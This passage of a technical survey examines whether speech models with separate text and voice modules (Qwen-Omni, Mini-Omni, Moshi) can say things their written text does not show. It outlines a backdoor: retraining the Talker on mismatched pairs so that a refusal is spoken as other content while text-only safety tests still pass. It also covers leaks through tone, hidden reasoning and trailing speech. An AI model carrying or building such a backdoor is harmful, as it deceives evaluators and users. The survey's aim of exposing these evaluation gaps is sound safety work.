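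These scores come from tests in which the model hears a request and answers in text. As with Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech tests give the model the text to read aloud, so they don't test spoken refusals. The team explain that they lacked suitable tests for anything else.

### Retraining the Talker without the Thinker

The reply reaches the Talker as token embeddings, so someone outside Alibaba can retrain the Talker without running most of the Thinker. The main obstacle was the training data, because Alibaba did not release the encoder it used to turn its recordings into speech tokens.

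Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, identified an encoder that produces matching tokens. Other users had suspected Mimi, a public codec from the laboratory Kyutai. Mimi's codebook vectors partly predicted the corresponding embeddings in Qwen3-Omni, while those of another codec with the same architecture but different weights did not. Chen then encoded the same recordings in many ways and measured the probability the Talker assigned to each set of tokens. It was highest for tokens from Kyutai's own software running Mimi at reduced numerical precision. To check that this test could tell encoders apart, Chen tried it on 13 small models trained on known tokens. The results do not prove that Alibaba used exactly the same weights, but the match was close enough for retraining.

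Chen then gave the Talker two new voices, one Chinese and one English, using about 23 minutes of recordings for each. Chen used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case 6.3 million. A toolkit that Chen released loads only the Thinker's embedding table, not the layers that compute hidden states. The toolkit runs on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and two and a half minutes of speech are enough to produce a recognisable voice.

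The retrained Talker read unfamiliar English sentences with a word error rate of about 1.2%. In the same study, the original Talker, with its preset voices, had a rate of 8.5%, far above the 1.39% that the Qwen team report on seed-tts-eval. The two tests used different sentences and speech recognisers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a Talker that does well on a standard test may be much less accurate in another setting.

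Chen's experiments are also evidence that the user's audio reaches the Talker and can alter its voice. When Chen put the retrained Talker back into the full model and typed English questions, it answered in the new English voice. When the same questions were spoken, the voice drifted towards the Chinese speaker's. On a scale where 1 means an identical voice, similarity to the typed-question answers fell from 0.995 to 0.81. The original model's voice stayed the same for both kinds of question, so the retraining caused the drift, probably because it had used only one speaker per language. Training on two women and two men for each language, with enough steps for each speaker, removed the drift. This side effect changed the voice rather than the words, and tests with only typed questions would have missed it.

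The same separation would let someone change the spoken words. Chen trained on recordings that matched their text, but the loss only rewards the Talker for reproducing the recorded speech tokens, whether or not they match the text. By training on deliberately mismatched pairs, a developer could probably teach the Talker to say something else whenever it receives a particular sentence, such as a common refusal. The Thinker's weights and written refusals would not change, so the altered model would score the same as the original on any safety test that evaluates only the text.

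## Qwen3.5-Omni: human preferences and a separate prompt for the voice

Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni in April 2026 and offers it through an API. It has hundreds of billions of parameters, compared with about 30 billion for Qwen3-Omni. The Talker still receives the reply as text, but it now handles text and speech in one sequence and learns from human rankings of its speech. It also now has its own system prompt, which sets the voice.

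### Text and speech tokens in one sequence

Qwen3-Omni's Talker handled text and speech on two parallel tracks. Speech needs more tokens than text, and this mismatch causes the skipped, mispronounced and misread words that *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* sets out to reduce. For example, "1,250 mg" is short on the page but takes about three seconds to say, so the Talker's speech can get out of sync with the text.

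The team's remedy is ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), which merges the tracks into a single sequence of some text tokens, some speech tokens, then more text. A fixed pattern, such as one text token for every four speech tokens, would suit some languages badly, because tokenisers split words into more pieces in some languages than in others. ARIA sets only an upper limit, which adapts to each item. Suppose a complete item has L text tokens and M speech tokens, and any opening stretch of it (a prefix) has ℓ and m. Every prefix must satisfy

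$$\frac{m}{\ell}\le\frac{M}{L},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac{m}{M}\le\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

In the second form, which is easier to interpret, the fraction of speech produced so far cannot exceed the fraction of text supplied so far.

If the refusal "I can't help with that" has seven text tokens and 21 speech tokens, one for each 80-millisecond frame, its overall speech-to-text token ratio is 3. The Talker may then produce up to three speech tokens after the first text token and a total of six after the second. A fourth speech token after only one text token would raise the ratio to 4 and break the rule. The Talker may also take in all seven text tokens before producing any speech. The last speech token can never come before the last text token.

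The rule stops speech from running ahead of the text, and interleaving can keep each word close to the sounds that pronounce it. But ARIA counts tokens without checking which words they pronounce, and it doesn't prevent extra speech at the end. If the Talker finished the refusal and added 120 speech tokens of dangerous instructions, M would rise from 21 to 141 and the overall ratio to about 20, and every prefix would still satisfy the rule. ARIA therefore helps with misreadings much more than with added content.

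The report doesn't explain how the Talker applies the limit during a conversation, before the total number of speech tokens in the reply is known. Presumably the Talker learns the spacing from training recordings, where the total is known.

The team also does not compare the same model with and without ARIA. In a test where the model copies a voice from one language and speaks another, Qwen3.5-Omni made fewer errors than Qwen3-Omni in 11 of 12 language pairs. From Chinese to Korean, for example, the error rate fell from 5.13% to 4.03%. The new model is also much larger, so ARIA may account for only part of the improvement.

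Another problem with error rates at this level of accuracy is that a Talker can evidently achieve a lower rate than the reference recordings without sounding better to a listener. On a test set covering nine further languages, the team ran the speech recogniser on both the recordings and the Talker's output, and the recordings had the higher error rate in every language. In Urdu, the rate was 17.8% for the recordings and 14.8% for the Talker. Many of these errors probably come from the recogniser.

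### What the Thinker learns

The team first trains separate teacher models for vision, audio and text tasks such as coding and reasoning, then trains a single model on data the teachers generate.

The resulting model answered typed questions better than spoken ones, and the next stage addresses this gap. For each question that exists in both forms, the Thinker answers the typed version, and the team trains it to give the same answer to the spoken version. This could carry its refusals over from text to speech if the questions include harmful requests, but the report doesn't say whether they do.

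This method may push the Thinker towards ignoring the speaker's tone of voice. A plain transcript doesn't record tone, so the target answer is the same whether the speaker sounds frightened or amused.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, with rewards meant to reduce unintended language switching, an inconsistent persona and a tendency to stop following instructions as a conversation gets longer. None of these is explicitly about safety, though better instruction-following over many turns might help the model keep to a developer's restrictions. On VoiceBench, the test suite that includes AdvBench's harmful requests, the report gives one combined score, 93.1 for the larger version, which doesn't show how often the model refused those requests.

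### Human judgement and word error rate

The Talker's delivery training combines DPO on human-annotated pairs with reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards.

Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker learned from automatic scores for wrong words and misplaced pauses. A person comparing two recordings can also respond to pitch, rhythm and warmth. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, showed how far automatic scores and human preferences can diverge. They trained a Korean speech synthesiser on the voice of a call-centre agent, then compared the effects of reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined character error rate with a likelihood score, and DPO, in rounds of 200 pairs that people had ranked. Twenty-seven listeners cast 596 votes on which of two recordings had the more natural pitch and flow, and the researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings.

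| Version of the synthesiser | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| Reinforcement learning on the automatic reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| DPO on human rankings, round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO on human rankings, round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO on human rankings, round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

Listeners liked the most accurate version least because its pitch had become nearly monotone. On the usual Elo scale, they would prefer the second DPO version to it about 92% of the time. The evidence that training on human rankings improved the starting model is much weaker. The best round rated 40 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the other two rounds rated below it.

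Unlike Shin and colleagues, the Qwen team don't state what they asked their annotators to judge. Their report leaves out whether the annotators heard the user's question, whether they saw the written reply, and how they were supposed to weigh a wrong word against a dull voice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a separate speech synthesiser, describes a similar combination of DPO on human feedback and rule-based rewards, and doesn't give the criteria either.

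The criteria matter for refusals. An annotator who hears only "I can't help with that" can pick the warmer recording, but can't tell that a playful reading is wrong for a user who has just threatened to hurt someone. If annotators tend to prefer warm voices, DPO will make the Talker sound warm in general, perhaps even when it should sound firm.

Preference training can change details as small as the stress on one word. *EmpDPO* (2026) used DPO with a few thousand pairs to make a speech model emphasize selected words more strongly, and listeners rated it about as natural as before. Stress can alter what a refusal implies, since stressing "that" in "I can't help with *that*" suggests that a slightly different request might work.

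The Qwen team don't specify their rule-based rewards either. If the rules mostly reward accurate transcripts, they could work against the annotators' preferences, as the automatic reward did in Korean. But automatic rewards can also cover delivery. *EmphTTS* (2026) adds one for emphasis, partly because human rankings are expensive to collect.

### A prompt for the Talker alone

Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker has a system prompt that specifies the voice through a written description, speech tokens from a recording, or both. The team uses it for voice cloning and style control. The Thinker's content training shapes the reply but doesn't determine what an operator puts in this prompt.

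According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference*, a developer uploads a recording, ideally 10 to 20 seconds long, and receives a name for the new voice. The developer's program passes that name as a session setting when a conversation starts. A transcript of the conversation would look the same whichever voice the developer chose.

A recording can convey how someone speaks as well as who they are. The Qwen Team found that Qwen3-TTS preserves rhythm and intonation better when it clones a voice from a recording and its transcript than from a single vector representing the speaker. If Qwen3.5-Omni's voice prompt works similarly, a sample in a sneering voice could make every later refusal sound sneering.

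Users can also ask aloud for a different volume, speed or emotion. If someone asks for a flirtatious voice and then makes a harmful request, the Thinker might write a good refusal, but the Talker might deliver it flirtatiously.

The Talker's early training also includes following instructions about how to speak. A tester should therefore check whether an instruction in the Talker's prompt can add or replace words as well as change the tone. A safety test that uses only the default voice would miss any such changes to the words.

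### The same refusal in different tones

Suppose a user asks for help getting into a former partner's email account, and the Thinker writes "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." This is a refusal if the voice is sincere, but a mocking voice makes it an insult to a user who may be in distress, and a smiling voice with a rising pitch may make it sound like an invitation to ask again. A safety test that checks only the text gives the same result for all three.

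Tone carries far less detail than words, so it can't convey a set of instructions, but it can answer a yes-or-no question. If somebody asks whether their ex still uses the same password, "I couldn't possibly say" in a knowing voice comes close to a yes.

*XBot-Omni* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model whose Talker follows Qwen3.5-Omni's design, with a third module, the Actor, for body movement and facial expression. The Actor uses hidden states from both the Thinker and the Talker, so when the robot says that an apple is "right there", the Actor can identify the object and point at it. This can make the robot easier to understand, but it also means that information can reach the user without appearing in the text. For example, a robot might decline to say where the medicine is but still point to the cupboard. The paper doesn't report such a case, and its tests cover the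 quality of the movement rather than refusals.

### Passing emotion from the Thinker to the Talker

A developer who wants to control tone needs a way to pass it from the Thinker to the Talker. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmoOmni* that existing thinker-talker models lose emotional detail in this step because they rely on hidden states to convey it. This criticism fits Qwen2.5-Omni better than its successors.

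They instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni's 7-billion-parameter Thinker to describe the emotion in text. It writes, in order, an analysis of the user's emotion, the user's intention, a strategy for responding, and the reply. A small language model converts the strategy into an instruction for the voice, for example to sound playful and exaggerated. A new Talker receives that instruction and the reply.

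Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how well the emotion in the resulting speech suited the user, from 0 to 2. On English dialogues, EmoOmni scored 1.36 and the original Qwen2.5-Omni 0.93. On Chinese dialogues, Tian and colleagues also tried their Thinker with several other speech synthesisers:

| Thinker | Talker or synthesiser | Emotional fit (0–2) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Its own | 1.20 | 1.17% |
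| EmoOmni | Llasa-3B, which cannot follow voice instructions | 1.61 | 4.45% |
| EmoOmni | VoiceSculptor | 1.64 | 6.62% |
| EmoOmni | EmoOmni's own | 1.67 | 4.72% |
| EmoOmni | Seed-TTS 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.73% |
| EmoOmni | Qwen3-TTS | 1.76 | 2.40% |

The improvement over Qwen2.5-Omni is 0.47 points, and 0.41 of it remains with Llasa-3B, which received no usable instruction about tone. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from better words, which the judge also heard. Tian and colleagues never compared hidden states with written instructions in the same Talker, so they haven't shown that hidden states lose the emotion.

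Twenty listeners rated the complete EmoOmni system higher than Qwen2.5-Omni for emotional fit (1.56 against 1.03), a gap well outside the margins of error. They also rated EmoOmni's speech as slightly more natural (4.17 against 3.96 out of 5) despite its higher error rate, but those margins overlap.

The written strategy helps with safety checks, regardless of its effect on quality. An inspector or a filter can read "sound playful" next to a refusal and flag it before the Talker produces any speech. The inspector would still have to listen to the speech, because the Talker follows such instructions imperfectly. EmoOmni scored 1.57 out of 2 for following them in Chinese and 1.26 in English.

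### Training on words and tone together

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models take account of the user's tone. Its synthetic test questions use the same sentence spoken in two ways that call for different replies. For example, when an adult asks for instructions on buying stock, the model should explain the steps, but when a child asks in the same words, it should mention that a parent or guardian may need to open the account. Other pairs contrast happy with angry speakers, or sincere praise with sarcasm.

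An automatic judge scored the spoken replies from 1 to 5 on both content and delivery. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 3.37, compared with 3.18 for a simple chain of speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser, which discards the user's tone. Scores near 3 are typical of a model that gives the same reply to both versions, because it often earns 5 for one and 1 for the other. One would expect this behaviour from a model trained to answer speech as if it were text.

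Yang and colleagues then trained Kimi-Audio, an open model that predicts text and audio tokens from a shared network. They began with supervised training on example replies in suitable tones, followed by reinforcement learning. The model produced eight replies to each question, a reward model scored the audio, and training favoured the replies that scored above the average of the eight.

| Kimi-Audio | Automatic judge | Human listeners |
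|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| After supervised training | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.38 | 4.30 |

The human scores come from ten listeners who hadn't seen the scoring guide, and they cover a subset of the questions. The reward model learned from a judge much like the one in the middle column, so the model could have raised its score in that column by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The human scores make it unlikely that this explains most of the gain.

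The listeners were also more lenient than the experts who wrote the guide, and often gave high marks even when a tone was slightly off. Qwen3.5-Omni's annotators may have done the same if nobody told them what to listen for.

In a separate comparison, four synthesisers spoke the same replies, which gives a rough idea of how much tone matters by itself. Experts' average scores ranged from 3.97 for the flattest synthesiser to 4.47 for the most expressive. The gap is modest partly because the scoring guide gives 4 out of 5 to a reply with the right words in a neutral voice. A model trained with a reward built on this guide could therefore gain much more from fixing its words than its tone.

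This reward still differs from the ones the Qwen team describe, because it scores the words and the voice together, as a response to a particular person's speech. It could give a mocking refusal a lower score. Developers applying it to a thinker-talker model would have to decide which module to update when the words are right but the tone is wrong, a question that Kimi-Audio's shared network avoids. Yang and colleagues chose not to use Qwen2.5-Omni for a more practical reason: Alibaba hadn't released its speech tokeniser.

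## Mini-Omni: one model writes and speaks in parallel

Mini-Omni generates text and speech in parallel in a single network, with no separate Talker. Xie and Wu (2024) released it in August 2024 as a small open model built on the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2-0.5B. In its basic design, the same hidden state produces both the text and the speech, so the text doesn't fully determine what is spoken. The Qwen team say in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* that Mini-Omni motivated the two parallel tracks in their Talker, though they used a second network to generate speech.

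Ji and colleagues describe PSLM, a model from about the same time that also generates text and speech in parallel to reduce delay. They warn that parallel generation may make the replies worse.

### Eight tokens at every step

Mini-Omni's codec, SNAC, represents each short frame of sound with seven tokens, one in each of seven layers. At every step, the network predicts one text token and one token for each speech layer. The first speech layer runs one step behind the text, the second runs one step behind the first, and so on. For the refusal "I can't help with that.", split into seven text tokens, the schedule looks like this:

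| Step | Text | Speech layer 1 | Speech layer 2 | Speech layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | – | – | – |
| 2 | can | Frame 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 't | Frame 2 | Frame 1 | – |
| 8 | End of text | Frame 7 | Frame 6 | Frame 1 |
| 9 | Padding | Frame 8 | Frame 7 | Frame 2 |

The first audio frame is complete only at step 8, and by then the model has written the whole refusal. In longer replies, the text also finishes well before the speech. Arora and colleagues compare the process to text-to-speech because the finished text guides most of the sound.

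The released code shows how each step works. The network averages the embeddings of the eight previous tokens into one vector and computes a hidden state from it and the earlier context. An output matrix converts that hidden state into eight probability distributions, and the system samples from each one separately:

$$P(t_k,a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,7}\mid h_k)=P(t_k\mid h_k)\prod_{i=1}^{7}P(a_{k,i}\mid h_k)$$

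Here t_k is the text token at step k, a_{k,i} is the token in speech layer i, and h_k is the hidden state.

The text token sampled at step k therefore affects speech tokens only from the next step onwards, as one eighth of the averaged input. Without the delay, a word and its sound would begin at the same step, and the system could sample "doctor" for the text and the start of "physician" for the speech.

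Xie and Wu also describe an optional speech adapter, which adds six transformer blocks between the hidden state and the speech predictions. It resembles a small Talker attached to the end of the network. The public version of Mini-Omni doesn't support the adapter.

### What the text leaves open

Mini-Omni generates speech with the full language model rather than a smaller Talker. The model also has the user's question in its context. If it can compose a harmful answer as text, it may also be able to compose one as speech, even while the text track contains a refusal.

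Training discourages the speech from diverging from the text, because the network learns from speech that matches the text beside it. Mini-Omni's weakness at working out answers of any kind also makes divergence less likely, but a larger model with the same design would not have that limitation. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mini-Omni scored 1.7% on a set of spoken mathematics questions, compared with 63.7% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni.

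Mini-Omni also has to learn for itself which sounds belong to which words. Ji and colleagues contrast this with Moshi, whose developers supply explicit alignments between text and speech. As in Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech can continue after the text ends. Mini-Omni's code then fills the text track with padding until the last speech layer produces an end marker.

*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* reports that in a related model, where one hidden state also feeds both a text output and a speech output, the text sometimes ended while the speech carried on. To keep such faults from dominating their results, the researchers made adjustments that included adding 15 to the score of the end-of-speech token whenever it was among the 150 most likely candidates, which multiplies its odds by about 3.3 million. The model continues recorded speech and wasn't trained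 to refuse requests, so this is evidence that speech can continue after the text ends, but not that the extra speech would be harmful.

### Taking the text from a silent run

Mini-Omni gave simpler answers when it spoke than when it only wrote. Xie and Wu suspected that the network was too small or had been trained on too little audio. Tan and colleagues later measured a similar decline in Step-Audio-2-mini.

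Xie and Wu's workaround, batch-parallel decoding, runs the same network on two copies of the question at once. One run produces only text, and the other produces text and speech. At every step, the system replaces the speaking run's text token with the one from the text-only run. In *Mini-Omni2*, which describes a successor that also processes images, Xie and Wu (2024) say that this transfers the model's text abilities to its speech with few extra resources.

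In the code, the text-only run receives the same end-of-audio marker in all seven speech tracks at every step, so its text, like a Thinker's, never depends on generated speech. If a developer trains the text-only mode to refuse harmful requests, the model should refuse them equally often in the text that accompanies its speech.

But the text and speech now come from different hidden states:

$$t_k\sim P(\cdot\mid h^{T}_k),\qquad a_{k,i}\sim P(\cdot\mid h^{S}_k)$$

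The state h^T belongs to the text-only run and h^S to the speaking run. The text-only run may refuse a harmful request that the speaking run would have answered. The speaking run then receives the refusal one token at a time, while its own hidden states may still make a harmful reply more likely. It will probably read out the refusal, since it learned to speak the text it receives. Still, speech seems most likely to depart from the text on requests like these. A tester could find them easily by logging the speaking run's discarded text tokens, comparing them with the replacement text, and listening first to the replies where the two differ.

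### Three training stages, with no preference training

Xie and Wu call their training method "Any Model Can Talk", because they intend it to add speech to an existing language model while preserving most of its abilities. It has three stages:

| Stage | What they train | What they freeze | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adapters for incoming and outgoing speech | The language model | Transcribing speech and reading text aloud |
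| 2 | The language model | The adapters | Answering in text, including when the question is spoken |
| 3 | The whole model | Nothing | All tasks, including spoken replies |

The model mainly learns to answer spoken questions in the second stage. Any refusals it learns there can still change in the third stage, when training on speech updates the same weights. Freezing a Thinker while training its Talker avoids this problem.

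Mini-Omni2 is trained in a similar order but doesn't learn to speak until the third stage, when it also learns to stop talking if somebody says "Stop Omni". Xie and Wu start from the base version of Qwen2-0.5B, which has not had the instruction tuning that usually teaches a model to refuse, so it would have to learn to refuse mostly from the examples they add.

Neither model has any reported preference or safety training. One of Mini-Omni's datasets comes from Anthropic and is named "Rlhf" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but Xie and Wu use it only as spoken questions and answers for the model to imitate.

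### How often the words match in MiniMind-O

*MiniMind-O Technical Report* (May 2026) describes a system about one fifth the size of Mini-Omni. It has a separate four-layer Talker, but its developer trains text and speech together with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\lambda\sum_{q=1}^{8}\mathcal{L}^{(q)}_{\text{audio}}$$

The first term scores the Thinker's text predictions. The others score the Talker's predictions for each of eight codebooks, and λ sets their weight. Each term compares one kind of token with its own target, so no term compares the generated speech with the generated text. The model learns to match them from training examples in which the speech and text match. In the stages that update the full model, the audio terms can also change the Thinker's weights, which may alter the text it generates.

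The Talker reads a hidden state from the middle of the Thinker. The developer found that states from deeper layers led to more speech errors, and argues that the last layer is too specialised in choosing the next text token. An embedding contains no context, so it can't show whether the Mandarin character 地 should sound like *de* or *di*, which depends on the sentence. Qwen3-Omni's larger Talker reads embeddings and can infer the pronunciation from the surrounding text, but a Talker with four layers may be too small to do this.

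To measure departures, the developer asked MiniMind-O, Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 the same 20 questions, requested one-sentence answers, and compared a transcript of each spoken answer with the model's own text. For 14 questions, all three models had a character error rate of zero. One of the others, about the speed of light, distorts the averages:

| Model | Average WER, all 20 answers | Average WER without the speed of light |
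|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| MiniMind-O | 9.7% | 2.5% |

MiniMind-O's WER on that question was 147%. The developer attributes this mainly to number formatting. The text can contain "299,792,458" while the speech recogniser writes the number in words, so the voice may have read the text correctly.

The speed-of-light answer also undermines the developer's conclusion that MiniMind-O struggles most with medium-length English answers. The 11 answers of 16 to 30 words had an average WER of 14.2%, but without that answer the average is about 0.9%. MiniMind-O may still have trouble with longer speech, as the developer observed elsewhere, but this comparison barely supports that.

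Without the formatting problem, Mini-Omni's shared network and MiniMind-O's separate Talker follow their text about equally well. However, the questions covered harmless subjects such as rainbows and better sleep, and the developer acknowledges that the evaluation does not cover safety. Twenty answers are also too few to detect rare departures from the text. Even if all 20 had matched perfectly, the true departure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

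### Reasoning that the user never hears

Mini-Omni-Reasoner, from August 2025, is a thinker-talker model despite its name. Xie and colleagues built its Thinker from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni and trained a new Talker. The Thinker repeatedly writes two tokens of the reply followed by eight tokens of reasoning, and the Talker voices only the reply. The Thinker writes about 100 tokens a second, so the Talker gets about 20 reply tokens a second, enough for continuous speech. The user hears the reply without waiting for the reasoning to finish.

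The private reasoning is supposed to affect the speech by changing the reply, so it can determine what the user hears even if the Talker never receives it. For example, if the Thinker writes "I can't help with that.", its first two tokens are "I can", which could equally begin an offer to help. Eight reasoning tokens come before the "'t" that makes it a refusal, and 24 come before the full stop.

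The reply can also get ahead of the reasoning, for example by stating a result that the Thinker has not yet derived. To discourage this, Xie and colleagues wrote training replies that begin with light conversational phrases and give the substance later. They then used a GPT model to check the interleaved examples and discarded those that gave an answer too early. This check applied to the training data, so it doesn't show how often the finished model answers too soon.

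A more serious failure would be for the Talker to voice reasoning that should stay private. For example, a user might ask how many of a relative's heart pills would be fatal. The Thinker might calculate a number in its reasoning and then output a refusal. The number could still reach the audio in at least two ways.

The Thinker could write the number in a position reserved for the reply. When Xie and colleagues trained the model without markers between reasoning and reply, it drifted away from the alternating pattern. When they trained it to predict the markers, it put them in the wrong places. In the final version, the program inserts the markers at fixed intervals. This keeps the positions regular, but the Talker will still read out whatever the Thinker writes in a reply position. A number written there would also appear in the reply text, so a text filter could catch it.

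The number could also leak if the Talker receives more than the reply. In Xie and colleagues' equations, the Talker receives only reply tokens, so the reasoning can affect the speech only through the words of the reply. But they also write that they train the Talker to produce speech "from the interleaved outputs", which would include the reasoning. If the Talker receives both the reasoning and the reply, it has to learn to stay silent during the reasoning, and it might fail. Passing the Talker hidden states from the reply positions could also leak the number, less visibly, because the Thinker computes those states with the number already in its context.

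Xie and colleagues report no measurement of how often reasoning leaks into the speech or whether the speech matches the reply text. They report that accuracy on spoken mathematics rose from 63.7% to 68.6%, although training on 3 million mathematics problems may account for some of the gain. Spoken replies averaged 42.9 words, compared with 116.1 for a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that speaks its reasoning aloud. The shorter replies suggest that most of the reasoning stays silent, but one leaked number would hardly change the average length.

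## Moshi: each moment of speech is preceded by its text

Moshi listens and speaks at the same time. Kyutai, the laboratory that developed the Mimi codec, released it in September 2024, a month after Mini-Omni. Both models generate text and speech in parallel, but Moshi generates each text token just before the speech tokens for the same moment. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) call this stream of text the "inner monologue" in *Moshi*.

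Most voice models wait for the user to finish before they answer, but in human conversation, two people talk at once for 10 to 20% of the speaking time. Moshi therefore has no turns. It continuously takes in the user's audio and produces its own, although its output is close to silence while the user talks.

### How one step works

Mimi divides sound into frames of 80 milliseconds and represents each with eight speech tokens. The first mostly identifies the speech sound, and the other seven add acoustic detail. Each Moshi step has 17 tokens: one for its own text, eight for its own speech and eight for the user's speech. The user's words have no text stream because Kyutai thought transcribing them in real time would be hard.

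Two networks share the work. The Temporal Transformer has 7 billion parameters and starts from the weights of Helium, Kyutai's own text model. The Depth Transformer, with about 600 million, is the speech decoder. At step s they compute

$$z_s=\text{Temporal}(V_1,\dots,V_{s-1})$$

$$\ell_{s,i}=\text{Depth}(z_s,\;t_s,\;a_{s,1},\dots,a_{s,i-1})$$

V_s stands for all 17 tokens of step s, t_s for the text token and a_{s,i} for Moshi's i-th speech token. The context vector z_s is the Temporal Transformer's hidden state. A linear layer turns z_s into a probability for each of 32,000 text tokens, and the system samples t_s from these probabilities. The Depth Transformer then computes scores ℓ for the first speech token, and the system samples that token. The same process repeats for the other seven.

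People speak only three or four text tokens a second, while Moshi takes 12.5 steps. Padding tokens fill the gaps, and a special token marks the end of the padding just before a new word. Suppose Moshi is partway through "I can't help with that", and "can't" lasts four steps:

| Step | Text token | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | End of padding | End of "I" |
| 20 | can | Start of "can't" |
| 21 | 't | Middle of "can't" |
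| 22 | Padding | Middle of "can't" |
| 23 | End of padding | End of "can't" |
| 24 | help | Start of "help" |

At step 20, the Temporal Transformer has processed everything up to step 19, including the user's voice. The system samples "can", and the Depth Transformer uses both that token and z_20 to choose the first speech token. The seven acoustic tokens run one step late, so at step 20 they fill in the detail for frame 19. The sound for frame 20 is complete after step 21, which gives Moshi a theoretical delay of 160 milliseconds.

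Choosing the text token first serves the same purpose as Mini-Omni's one-step delay, which keeps the text and the speech from starting on different words.

### What the text token leaves out

At step 22 the text token is padding, so it gives the Depth Transformer no word to pronounce. The rest of "can't" has to come from the context vector, which draws on the earlier text and sound. About 65% of the text tokens in English conversation are padding, so the Depth Transformer gets the words from the context vector most of the time. A developer therefore can't make the speech depend on the text alone by disconnecting the context vector.

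The context vector may also help when the text is ambiguous. At step 20 the text is "I can", and the "'t" that makes it a refusal arrives one step later. "Can" and "can't" often have different vowels, so the Depth Transformer benefits from a prediction of the next token.

The same vector also depends on the user's request, because the Temporal Transformer reads the user's audio at every step. So, as in Qwen2.5-Omni, identical written refusals don't guarantee identical spoken words.

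Moshi can make sound that its text doesn't account for. Défossez and colleagues compressed the model's weights to save memory and looked for faults in 500 samples. One fault was sound continuing while the text stream contained only padding. In one version compressed to 3 bits per weight, this affected 5.9% of windows about five seconds long. The researchers describe the sound as background noise, but they detected it by measuring how varied the speech tokens were, which wouldn't distinguish noise from words. The uncompressed model had far fewer faults, with none of any kind in 95.8% of windows.

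### Removing the inner monologue

To find out how much the inner monologue text contributes, Kyutai trained versions of Moshi with and without it. In one test, each version continued three-second recordings, and a small language model scored the transcripts. With the inner monologue, the average transcript grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, and its negative log-likelihood fell from 3.65 to 2.77, meaning that the words were more predictable as English. Length matters because weak speech models tend to fall silent. None of the other design changes in the comparison helped as much.

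The effect on spoken question answering was just as large:

| Version | Web Questions | LlaMA Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without inner monologue | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Moshi | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, answering in text | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

The first row matters most for safety. A model with this design answered about a fifth of the LlaMA Questions without text, so it can work out some content directly in speech. This is a stronger result than a Talker that only reads out a script could achieve. However, the text-free version had to learn to speak without text, whereas the normal version learns from recordings in which the speech matches the text. The normal version does get some practice without text, because Kyutai hid text tokens with a probability of 30% during early training.

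A short answer, such as the name of a capital, is also much easier to produce than a set of instructions. If a larger model could answer hard questions without its inner monologue, a written refusal would be weaker evidence about what it might say aloud.

### Moving the text earlier or later

In ordinary conversation, Moshi's text and speech belong to the same step. Kyutai also trained versions in which one stream runs two seconds ahead of the other. The order of the streams determines which one controls the content, while the architecture and loss stay the same.

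When the speech comes before its text, the model becomes a speech recogniser, and the system feeds in recorded audio and samples only the text. Putting the text first makes the model a speech synthesiser. It then generates the padding, which sets the rhythm, but the system supplies the next word of a script whenever the model would generate a word. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, the recogniser had a word error rate of 5.7% and the synthesiser 4.7%. Neither was the best of its kind at the time, but the synthesiser's speech clearly follows its text.

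In a conversation, each text token precedes its finished sound by only about one step (80 milliseconds), so a filter that waits for a whole sentence has to hold back the audio. If the text ran two seconds ahead, a filter would receive six to eight text tokens before the user heard them, but the delay would spoil the quick exchanges that Moshi was built for.

A filter could act faster by controlling the padding. Forcing the end-of-padding token makes Moshi start talking, and forcing padding keeps it silent. A filter that detects a dangerous word could therefore cut the reply short, although the user might already have heard the start of it.

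### Moshi's safety tests

Moshi's original content training used synthetic conversations, including some in which a user asks for something unethical or sexually explicit and Moshi refuses. The loss covers both the text and the speech tokens, so these conversations train Moshi to write refusals and to speak them. When a developer trains only a Thinker, the voice gets no such training.

Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi with ALERT, a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Moshi scored 83.05 out of 100, where higher is safer. GPT-4 scored 99.18, and the open text model Mistral scored 75.45. Moshi did worst on prompts about cannabis (62.95) and other drugs (65.79), and best on prompts that encourage extreme thinness (99.58).

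They scored only Moshi's text, partly to make it easier to compare with text models. They acknowledge that irony and tone can change the meaning of speech. The score therefore doesn't measure whether Moshi spoke the refusals it wrote.

Their other safety tests do examine the audio, but for different risks. One checked whether Moshi imitated the user's voice, which can't be detected from text. In 100 hours of generated conversation, 98.7% of Moshi's segments sounded closer to its own earlier voice than to the other speaker's. The remaining 133 sounded closer to the other speaker's, though some of these may be mistakes by the software that compared the voices.

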